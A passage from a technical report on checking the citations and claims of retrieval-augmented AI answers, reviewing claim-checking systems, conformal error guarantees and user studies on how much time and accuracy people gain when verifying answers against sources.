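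Splitting can also hide an error. Careless splitting might turn the migraine answer into two claims, that the drug reduces attacks by 40% and that it is suitable for patients aged 12 and over. A passage supports each claim, so both pass, although no passage supports the original sentence. Each claim therefore has to keep its conditions. But if claims are too long, the system has to delete correct text along with the mistakes.

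### VeriCite deletes unsupported sentences

*CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)* (Wu, Ko and colleagues) describes an entry to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US standards institute NIST runs. In this system, a language model compares each finished sentence with the candidate passages and keeps only the passages that directly support it. This removes bad citations but leaves the sentence unchanged.

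VeriCite goes further and deletes sentences. Its checker is an entailment model, a classifier that reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, describe three stages:

1. Draft. The generator answers the question from five retrieved passages and cites them. The entailment model reads each sentence with its cited passages, and VeriCite discards any sentence that they don't imply.
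2. Evidence. The generator looks at each passage separately and decides whether it helps to answer the question. If it does, the generator writes an answer from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these sentences too, and VeriCite attaches a citation to each one that passes.
3. Final answer. The generator combines the surviving sentences. It puts them in order, removes repetition and merges citations, with an instruction not to change the meaning.

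VeriCite gives the generator the original passages again in the third stage, which helps resolve ambiguous references without a separate step for rewriting claims.

Qian and colleagues removed one part at a time to see what each contributes. The table shows their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ambiguous factual questions. Correctness is the share of the reference answers that appear in the text. The citation score combines citation precision and citation recall, and is high only if both are.

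| Version | Correctness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| Full VeriCite | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the first draft | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the passage-by-passage evidence | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| Without the entailment check | 41.6 | 68.9 |

In this test, removing the entailment check lowered the citation score to slightly below that of ordinary RAG but hardly changed correctness. Writing twice from the passages improved the answers.

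Across five models and four sets of questions, VeriCite raised the average citation score by 6 to 12 points over ordinary RAG and changed average correctness by less than one point. But on questions that ask for an explanation, all five models covered fewer of the points in the reference answers. With Llama 3, coverage fell from 12.8% to 10.6% while the citation score rose from 38 to 59.

VeriCite's citation scores may be inflated. They come from the ALCE benchmark, which also uses an entailment model to judge citations. Because VeriCite deletes whatever its own entailment model rejects, the remaining text will tend to score well with another such model.

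VeriCite also doesn't check the text again after the third stage. Every sentence that entered that stage had passed the earlier check, yet citation recall in the finished answers was only 81% for the version in the table. The generator apparently lost some of the support when it merged and rephrased the sentences.

### LLatrieval checks the passages first

An earlier system, *LLatrieval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), checks the retrieved passages before writing the answer. A language model judges whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, giving either a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 10 that must reach a set threshold. If the passages fail, the model writes a query for the missing information, searches again and selects the best passages from the old and new results. This repeats until the passages pass or the system reaches its search limit.

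In one example, the question is who is tallest: Trump, Biden or Obama. The retrieved passages give heights only for Biden and Obama, so the model searches for Trump's. VeriCite could not fill the same gap because it never searches again. LLatrieval produced better answers and citations on ALCE than the retrieval methods Li and colleagues compared it with.

But LLatrieval can't catch mistakes made while writing the answer, such as the one in the migraine example. The two checks address different failures, so a system could use both.

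### Checker accuracy and false alarms

The main public test of checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from 11 data sets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

A checker that guesses at random scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average in mid-November 2026 was 79.5%, from a model with 27 billion parameters. Their company's system, which combines three models, also scored 79.5%.

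A checker's size seems to matter little. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a checker with only one billion parameters to reason before giving a verdict, and it scored 78.1%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Scores vary far more between data sets. Leading systems reach about 90% on one but only about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions.

These scores cover only the fourth of the five steps. The benchmark supplies both the claim and the document, so a checker that has to split the answer into claims and find its own evidence can make further mistakes.

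Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how often a flag is right. Suppose 11% of claims are unsupported, the rate that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews, and a checker flags 80% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones. Out of 100 claims, the checker catches about nine of the 11 unsupported ones and misses about two. It also flags about nine of the 89 supported claims, so about half of its flags are wrong. Among the 82 or so claims that pass, about two are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 11% to about 2.7%.

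The assumed 80% is somewhat generous. Hobbs and Hinson also tested two of their three models alone. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The table shows the results of applying those rates to the same 100 claims, then the assumed checker's results for different shares of unsupported claims.

| Checker | Unsupported claims per 100 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are wrong | Error rate among passed claims |
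|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed (80% / 10%) | 11 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 50% | 2.7% |
| Measured (67% / 11%) | 11 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 57% | 4.4% |
| Assumed (80% / 10%) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 86% | 0.5% |
| Assumed (80% / 10%) | 43 | 34.4 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 14% | 14.4% |

When the generator improves, a flag from the same checker is therefore less likely to be correct. If 2% of claims are unsupported, about six in seven flags are false alarms. If 43% are unsupported, which is roughly the corrected figure for cited health claims in Overviews, most flags are correct, but one in seven of the claims that pass is still unsupported.

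Designers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed errors, or the reverse. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson defend this choice by arguing that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

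The better choice depends on what happens to a flagged claim. If the system deletes it, each false alarm removes something useful, and the assumed checker would remove a tenth of all supported claims. If the system shows the flag to a reader, a false alarm only takes time to look up. A reader who investigates only the flagged claims has about 18 to check instead of 100. The checker then acts as another screen, and the reader is the verifier. This reader won't investigate the two unsupported claims that the checker passes.

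### How often people and models agree

A checker's measured accuracy depends on human labels, and people often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's trained assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. Both judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

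When the assessors labeled sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentences. Two judges who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 34% of the time. On a separate set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it.

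GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It found no support for 18% of the sentences in the first set, compared with 35% for the assessors. It sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that shared only the sentence's theme.

The assessors also made mistakes, such as missing a statement in the middle of a passage. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences without seeing the earlier labels. This person agreed with GPT-4o on about 52% of them and with the original assessor on about a third. A checker's true accuracy could therefore be higher than its score against a single set of human labels.

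A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more closely. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.60 on disputed sentences from the first set, while the new human judge and GPT-4o scored 0.29. Both models may be good judges, but the gap suggests that they also share tendencies that people don't have. If so, a second model's approval adds less evidence than a second person's would.

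The next year's evaluation shows why leniency matters more for some uses than for others. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that the model GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems by support in much the same order as the assessors did, but gave nearly every system a higher score. On a scale where full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, six entries from Wu and colleagues' team received average citation scores of 0.29 to 0.32 from the assessors and 0.43 to 0.49 from the model.

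If a judge overrates every system equally, its ranking of them will still be right. That doesn't help a user with a single answer, because each verdict that is too lenient can let an unsupported claim through.

### TRAQ guarantees a set of answers

Unlike these checkers, two statistical methods guarantee a limit on the error rate. Both use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples with known answers so that new cases fail no more often than a chosen rate.

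*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies it separately to retrieval and to answering. TRAQ first sets a retrieval threshold so that the most relevant passage is kept for at least, say, 95% of questions. The generator then writes 30 answers for each passage kept. TRAQ groups answers with the same meaning and uses the size of each group as a measure of confidence. It sets a second threshold, for keeping groups, so that a correct answer is kept at least 95% of the time when the generator has the most relevant passage. TRAQ returns the answers kept from all the passages.

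The right answer can be missing only if at least one stage fails, so:

P(no correct answer in the set) ≤ P(retrieval fails) + P(answering fails, given the right passage)

With 5% for each stage, the total is at most 10%. This bound doesn't require the stages' errors to be independent, unlike multiplying two separately measured recalls.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- New questions come from the same distribution as the past examples.
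- The most relevant passage is among the retriever's top results, which were the top 20 in the experiments.
- The generator, given that passage, produces a correct answer at least once in its 30 attempts.

Li, Lee and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions that met the last two assumptions. On those questions, the sets contained a correct answer about as often as guaranteed, or more often. If only 80% of a product's questions met both assumptions, a 90% guarantee for those questions would ensure a correct answer in the set for only 72% of all questions.

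TRAQ also leaves the user to choose among several answers. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, its sets averaged between 6 and 13 answers with different meanings, depending on the dataset. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, TRAQ returned Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. James Mason is correct, but nothing in the set marks him as the right answer. Like a good screen, TRAQ guarantees recall, but someone still has to verify the candidates.

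### Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims

The second method returns a single answer with fewer claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 split its own answers into claims and give each a confidence score. The scoring method that worked best was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and merges the rest into a new answer.

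To set the threshold, people label the claims in a sample of past answers as correct or not. For each answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which, and above which, no false claim survives. With 50 past answers and an allowed failure rate of 20%, it puts the 50 cut-offs in order and uses the 41st:

(50 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 40.8, rounded up to 41

A new answer has its own unknown cut-off. If the new question resembles the old ones, this cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions relative to the 50 old cut-offs. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st of those 50 is 41/51, or 80.4%, and in those cases the threshold removes every false claim.

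The failure rate here is the share of answers that still contain a false claim, a stricter standard than the share of claims that are false. In the earlier example, the checker reduced the error rate among the claims it passed to 2.7%. If errors are independent, about 23% of answers that started with 12 claims would still contain an unsupported one.

Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographical answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% by deleting around half the claims. On questions put to Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. The deletions removed the date and place of birth and the award nominations from an answer about the journalist Michael Valpy. Another answer had listed four people named John Estes and asked for more information. The shortened version described only the blues guitarist, so a reader looking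 for a different John Estes would no longer learn that several people share the name.

The guarantee would hold even with random scores, because the threshold would rise until enough false claims were removed. An empty answer counts as correct, so poor scores can still meet the guarantee while leaving the user with less information.

Other conditions matter more. The new questions must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that both come from the same mix and their order carries no information. A threshold set on biographies of politicians may fail for answers about drug interactions. The human labels must be right, and the model that merges the surviving claims must not add or alter any. The guarantee also holds only on average, over many questions and many possible samples of past answers. In the experiments, the share of correct answers varied from one small sample to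 another with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out in its restatement of the framework that the method also judges each claim separately. It requires each surviving claim to be true without checking that the claims make sense together. If the system deletes the middle step of an argument, the conclusion may be correct but no longer follow from the remaining steps.

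### How much of the pipeline this restores

Claim checking restores several features of a semantic filter. The claims in an answer form a small pool, and each is judged separately. If the system only deletes claims, its output is a subset of that pool, at least until a model rewrites the remaining claims. With human labels for a representative sample, an operator can also estimate the error rate. A fixed label for each claim is harder to obtain because trained assessors and models often disagree.

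The comparison with a colonoscopy is still weak, because the checker may make the same errors as the generator. Both are usually language models and often read the same passages. If the assumed checker caught only half of a particular generator's unsupported claims instead of 80%, the error rate among passed claims would be 6.4% instead of 2.7%.

Qian and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they had Llama 3 check its own sentences in a test of 200 questions. The citation score was 73.0, compared with 80.1 when the entailment model did the checking and 79.2 when DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model, did. However, Llama 3 may be a poor checker in general, and the experiment did not test it on another model's sentences.

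A separate model can have a related weakness. During one form of training, the checker in *ThinknCheck* began to accept claims because they reused the document's wording. Generators often borrow wording from their passages, so such a checker could easily miss a dropped "most" or "in adults". Mohri and Hashimoto's score similarly gives the highest confidence to a false claim that GPT-4 repeats in all five extra answers. Their human labels compensate by raising the threshold, but this also deletes more true claims. VeriCite has no such correction.

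Most checkers also test whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so they would pass the outdated bowel test threshold if the answer cited the old NHS page. A new search might find the later announcement, but it could also return pages that someone wrote to be selected. Mohri and Hashimoto had annotators use Google to check whether GPT-4's claims were true, which makes the calibration labels more useful but also more expensive.

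A checker also can't restore what the answer left out, because it only checks claims the answer makes. It can even create an omission if a supported sentence is wrongly flagged and deleted. If the migraine answer had mentioned that the benefit disappeared after a year, losing that sentence would have made the answer misleading, even though every remaining claim had support.

The 2025 TREC results show that a well-supported answer can still be very incomplete. NIST's assessors edited lists of essential facts that models had extracted from relevant documents, then recorded which facts each answer contained. The entry with the best-supported citations scored 0.84 for support but fully covered only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 entries that the assessors graded this way. The most complete entry fully covered 39% but scored only 0.36 for support. Deleting its unsupported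 sentences could have raised its support score but not its coverage of the essential facts.

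## How much time and accuracy users gain when they check

Checkers pass some unsupported claims and flag many supported ones, so a user who needs a reliable answer still has to check some of its claims against their sources. People who design citations often argue that a good citation makes this faster. Whether the citation saves the user time overall depends on what the user would have done without it.

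Suppose a pharmacist needs one dosage limit from a 60-page guideline. Reading the guideline would take 90 minutes, and finding the limit with a keyword search would take five. An assistant answers in 20 seconds, and its citation opens the right paragraph, which takes 40 seconds to read. Getting and checking the answer therefore takes one minute, which is 89 minutes less than reading the guideline, four minutes less than searching it, and 40 seconds more than accepting the answer unchecked. Any claim about how much time the assistant saves depends on which of these alternatives is the baseline.

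The user's total cost has three parts:

cost = time to get the answer + claims checked × time per check + expected cost of missed errors

The expected harm from missed errors is the number of errors the user is likely to miss, multiplied by the harm each one would do. The user has to express this harm as time to add it to the other terms. A wrong release date for a film might do no harm, while a wrong dosage limit could do enough to outweigh all the other terms. Checking fewer claims, or checking each one faster, saves time but may let more errors through.

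### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of evidence. Their 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, reviewed tables of facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each table had five entries, such as where a study took place and what it found. Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong.

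The model had made no mistakes on these articles, so the researchers also asked it for plausible wrong answers. In a table about the capercaillie, a large grouse, one wrong entry placed the study in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. Another replaced the real finding, that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%, with an invented 35% rise in breeding success.

Only one group, of 54 people, could open and search the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the entry, and a third saw a language model's explanation of it.

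| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

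Passages cut the time per judgment by 28%, and explanations by 45%. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. From these results alone, explanations look like the best choice.

The acceptance rates change that conclusion. If exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, then:

correct judgments = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × wrong answers caught

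answers accepted = 0.7 × right answers accepted + 0.3 × (1 − wrong answers caught)

Solving these two equations for each group gives the estimates in the table. People who read an explanation accepted nearly every right answer but caught only about 40% of the wrong ones. In the overall score, the gain on right answers nearly cancels the loss on wrong ones, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

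By these estimates, users who check 100 answers with explanations instead of passages save 760 seconds but accept about 12 more wrong answers. Explanations are therefore the better choice only if a missed error does less harm than losing about 63 seconds. This ignores the right answers that users rejected, about 11 per 100 with passages and one with explanations. If redoing each of those takes a minute, the threshold rises to just under two minutes, which is still very low for a legal or medical question.

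People given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than those groups did. Irons and colleagues suggest that this trust could reinforce itself, since people who accept more answers may conclude that the AI is accurate and then check it less critically.

### Who took part and what the model had to explain

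The results cover only people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues dropped an article from a participant's results if the participant never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They also dropped any article that took someone less than 30 seconds, and replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. These rules make sense for comparing kinds of evidence, but they remove the users for whom a citation makes no difference, since someone who never opens a source spends no time checking and catches only the errors they can already recognise.

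The explanations were also biased by design, because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The model sometimes generated objections anyway, and the researchers kept them. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent verdict. A real checker would reject at least some wrong answers, so people would probably catch more than 40% of them with its help.

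The time comparison may also be skewed, because the recorded times cover only correct judgments. By the estimates above, when people in the explanation group judged correctly, they were accepting a right answer about 85% of the time, compared with about 71% for the passage group. If people take longer to reject a wrong answer than to accept a right one, this difference alone would make checking with explanations look faster.

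### Answers that draw on several parts of a text

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers (a study's location or the technology it used) from synthesised ones (a list of threats to the animal, a summary of the main finding or a set of recommended actions).

For simple answers, the kind of evidence made no detectable difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given an explanation. They were also more accurate than people given passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

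The two kinds of short evidence seem to have led to opposite mistakes. The explanation group accepted far more of the synthesised answers than the other groups, while the passage group accepted fewer than the group with the full article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it.

Participants in the passage group saw only the three paragraphs BM25 chose and could not get another if they needed it, just as a verifier can check only what passes the screen. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result, in which people who extracted information from retrieved passages were faster but missed more key information than people who searched the full text.

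Two of the five entries in each table were simple, so the overall averages may overstate the benefit of short evidence. Many sentences in a RAG answer combine information, as the migraine answer did, and short evidence could easily omit a passage such as the one-year follow-up.

### Highlighting evidence on the page

A system can leave the whole page open and mark the relevant parts instead of choosing passages for the user. *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that does this. When the user clicks a reference in the answer, the page scrolls to the evidence, which the extension highlights or boxes.

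The 92 participants, all students, each judged eight AI responses in a laboratory, four with highlights and references and four without. In the Find tasks, they checked an answer against a long, crowded page, such as a timetable or a map. In the Guide tasks, they decided whether an AI agent had correctly completed a series of steps across several pages. In one of these, the agent had to find a photograph of Trinity, a character in *The Matrix*, and add the clothes she wears to an Amazon cart.

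| | Accuracy without / with highlights | Seconds without / with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65% / 77% | 73 / 67 |
| Find | 53% / 62% | 77 / 75 |
| Guide | 76% / 88% | 80 / 74 |
| Response was right | 71% / 86% | 82 / 71 |
| Response was wrong | 60% / 70% | 76 / 77 |
| Evidence was text | 67% / 81% | 70 / 70 |
| Evidence was visual | 63% / 74% | 87 / 78 |

Highlights improved accuracy in every row. They saved time mainly when the response was right or the evidence was visual. When the response was wrong, users caught more errors but took just as long. Users may quickly confirm an answer when the highlight matches it, but when it doesn't, they are left wondering whether the evidence is elsewhere on the page.

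The size of the overall time saving is uncertain. An average over all tasks should lie between the Find and Guide figures, but the overall average of 73 seconds is below both 77 and 80, and the overall average of 67 seconds is below both 75 and 74. The accuracy gain is more certain, though accuracy remained low in the Find tasks. Each Find question had one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score about 50%. The students scored only slightly above that without highlights, and they still misjudged 38% of the responses with highlights.

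In the Guide tasks, the version without highlights apparently also left out the screenshots of each step. One participant, judging whether the agent had put an orange in a shopping cart, could not see the item and assumed it was there. Some of the gain in these tasks therefore comes from having the screenshots rather than from the highlighting.

The model also selected evidence imperfectly. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the same sets of tasks, 70% of the evidence it selected in the Find tasks matched what human annotators had marked, but only 47% did in the Guide tasks. Better selection might increase the gains.

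In an older experiment, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023, *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*) had GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games. Hovering over each linked number highlighted its cell in a table of statistics. In a separate check, more than 99% of such links led to the right cell.

The researchers recruited 60 people to judge four summaries each, two with links and two without. They planted an error in about half the summaries by raising or lowering one number by at most two. In a practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points, but he had scored 37. The link showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

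Links cut the average time per summary from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes, about 20%, and people found the task easier. They caught errors equally often with and without links, apparently because they had complete and correct data in front of them either way. Most RAG users have a harder task, because their sources are prose and the passage they need may not be among those retrieved.

### Fewer sentences to read

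A system that selects too little evidence may leave out a sentence the user needs, while one that selects too much wastes the user's time. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ranks every available sentence instead of selecting a fixed number. The user reads down the list until the evidence is sufficient.

One example is the claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes two sentences, one attributing the album to the band Forevermore and another saying that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A simple relevance ranking might put two sentences about the album first, although the second would add nothing. The system instead has a language model choose each sentence based on those it has already chosen.

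Alt and colleagues score each ranking by how many unnecessary sentences the user has to read:

score = 1 / (sentences read − fewest sentences needed + 1)

If the user reads three sentences when two were enough, the score is 0.5. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 on claims that needed one sentence, 0.73 on those that needed two, and 0.51 on those that needed three or more. Short evidence works best for simple claims, as it did in the CSIRO experiment.

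Five computer science students then judged 100 claims, using either the ranked list or a fixed selection of sentences. With the ranked list, they reached the right verdict 94% of the time and read 2.48 sentences on average, compared with 74% and 3.85 sentences with the fixed selection. Wrong verdicts were rare with both, and most of the difference in accuracy came from claims the students could not decide, which made up 5% of cases with the list and 23% with the selection.

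Five people are too few to show how users in general would behave. The comparison also favours the ranked list, because its users could keep reading while the other users had to decide from what they saw. Alt and colleagues counted sentences instead of seconds, and a user might spend longer on each sentence when deciding whether to stop.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark excludes claims that its source data labelled as having too little evidence. A ranked list helps least with these claims, because a user looking for support that does not exist has no clear point at which to stop. Such claims are common in practice. The audit of Google's AI Overviews found more claims that no cited page mentioned than claims that a cited page contradicted.

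Citations can also point to part of a sentence. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO World Heritage Site. The sentence containing the answer, 1981, also lists threats to the reef but does not name it. The paper's system cites only the part about the designation, along with an earlier phrase that names the reef.

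Chen and colleagues argue that such citations reduce the effort of checking, but they tested only how closely the citations matched those that people had marked. Training raised the word-overlap score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.46 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. No users took part, so the study did not test whether the citations save time. Shorter citations can also make errors harder to catch. If a system trims "in adults" from a sentence about the migraine drug, the citation is quicker to read but omits the words that show the answer is wrong.

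### Professionals checking long texts

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who had little reason to care about the answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism. Participants could question the model about the papers while they worked.

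For one draft, the interface linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, much as commercial products do. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, which splits both the answers and the papers into claims. It shows which of an answer's claims the papers support and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation cannot do.

The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

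reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / length of the longer version)

Average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale when people used PaperTrail, but they did not edit more of the model's text. Reliance, where a score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing, was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, which is not a significant difference.

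Lack of time may explain much of this. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per draft, and the system responded slowly. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". People also rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary links, and some found it cluttered. PaperTrail gave people a reason to check more claims but did not make each check quick or easy enough for them to act on it.

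The reliance score doesn't show whether the edited drafts were accurate, because correcting one crucial number changes almost none of the text and rewriting a correct paragraph makes someone score as highly independent. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behavior. Like the CSIRO researchers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded some people who did not engage, including those who finished each task in under ten minutes without using the tools.

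When a summary covers many documents, the user also has to find out which ones matter before checking anything. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrange the documents on a two-dimensional canvas. In one layout, the documents most relevant to the summary appear furthest to the left, and their vertical position shows which part of the summary they relate to. Another layout groups documents by topic, so a cluster far from every summary sentence may indicate a subject missing from the summary.

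Both layouts improved overall accuracy and reduced workload compared with an ordinary list of documents, although all versions showed the same links between claims and evidence. The gains were clearest when users had to judge which documents were relevant. So for long summaries, some of the effort of checking goes into finding the right document, and better citations within each document would not remove it.

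### Compared with ordinary search

The experiments described so far don't show whether people would do better to ignore the written answer and search for themselves. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) addressed this question by asking people to research and compare products using either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on a language model.

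People using the language model finished faster and made fewer but more complex queries. When the model's information was right, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search. When it was wrong, they tended to rely on it and made worse decisions. The experiment timed the whole decision, including any checking people chose to do, so it comes closer than the others to measuring what users gain in practice, although it used a 2023 model and shopping questions.

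Irons and colleagues report a similar result from a fact-checking experiment. People who read a language model's explanations worked efficiently but were more likely to accept false claims when the explanations supported those claims. Presenting the case for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

A comparison with the model alone measures something different. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could read the manual, ask a RAG assistant, or do both, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. The assistant displayed the passages it had used. The researchers tested models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

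People working with a RAG assistant answered significantly more accurately than the assistant did alone, whatever the size of the model. The gain may come from better searches as much as from checking answers, because people could rephrase a question, ask again or look in the manual, while the assistant alone got each question once, in its original wording.

The experiment had no group that used only the manual, so it cannot show whether the assistant helped people. The results suggest that users are poor judges of their assistant. They rated usability and satisfaction about the same for all three models, although the largest had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

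### Directing users to doubtful claims

A system can also save users time by marking doubtful claims, so that they check fewer claims overall. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured parts of a model's response by the model's confidence in them. People spotted substantially more wrong information and made more accurate decisions.

In their review of earlier work, Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe less encouraging experiments, in which marking individual uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often took users more time. The marks also did not reliably help users decide when to trust the model. If the marks make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, users accept fewer errors but also reject good information.

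Marking doubtful claims also implies that the unmarked ones are safe. Users may then pay less attention to a claim that the checker wrongly passes than they would if nothing were marked. A fair test would compare how many unmarked errors people catch with how many of the same errors they catch when nothing is marked.

### The parts of the cost that remain unmeasured

The experiments used different baselines and measured different parts of the cost.

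| Study | Compared with | Measure of time or effort | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | The full article | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same system without highlights | Seconds per task | Correct judgments |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | The same text without links | Minutes per summary | Correct judgments |
| Alt and colleagues | A fixed selection of sentences | Sentences read | Correct verdicts |
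| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Ordinary links to passages | Reported workload | None |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | A traditional search engine | Time per decision | Correct decisions |
| Froma and colleagues | The model alone | None | Correct answers |

The best-measured quantity is the time per check. In most of these experiments, researchers told people what to check, so the results don't show how many claims users would check by choice. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did count clicks on the evidence, which averaged 8.3 with ordinary links and 12.5 with PaperTrail. The difference was not significant, and users may have clicked because they were checking a claim or because the interface confused them. None of the studies measured how much a missed error would harm the user.

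As a rough illustration of why these gaps matter, suppose an answer has 12 claims and 11% are unsupported, as in Google's AI Overviews, for an average of 1.3 unsupported claims per answer. The table uses the times and estimated catch rates from the CSIRO experiment. Its last row assumes that the user checks only the claims an automatic checker flags, and that the checker flags 80% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones.

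| What the user does | Claims checked | Minutes spent checking | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Checks every claim against the full article | 12 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| Checks every claim against three passages | 12 | 6.6 | 0.25 |
| Reads an explanation of every claim | 12 | 5.1 | 0.79 |
| Checks only flagged claims against passages | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.47 |

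If a ten-minute search would have given the user the same information, checking every claim against full articles would use up nearly all the time the assistant saved. Checking every claim against passages would save about three minutes. Most of the potential saving therefore comes from checking fewer claims. Checking only the flagged claims takes less than a quarter of the time needed to read an explanation of every claim, and misses fewer errors.

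These figures are probably optimistic. CSIRO's participants judged five answers from the same article, so they became familiar with it, whereas the claims in a RAG answer may cite several pages. Many of the planted errors were also more obvious than a missing "most" or "in adults". The last row is also based on the assumption that users are as good at confirming the errors a checker flags as they are at catching errors in general.

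How much a user should check depends on how much time a missed error would waste, which nobody has measured. Checking the flagged claims takes about 82 seconds for each error caught, which is worthwhile for almost any question that matters. Checking the other ten claims takes more than five extra minutes and catches about 0.2 errors on average, so it is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about 25 minutes of the user's time.

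## How often users check, and how sources affect trust

In ordinary use, people decide for themselves whether to open a source, and they seldom do.

### Clicks in everyday search

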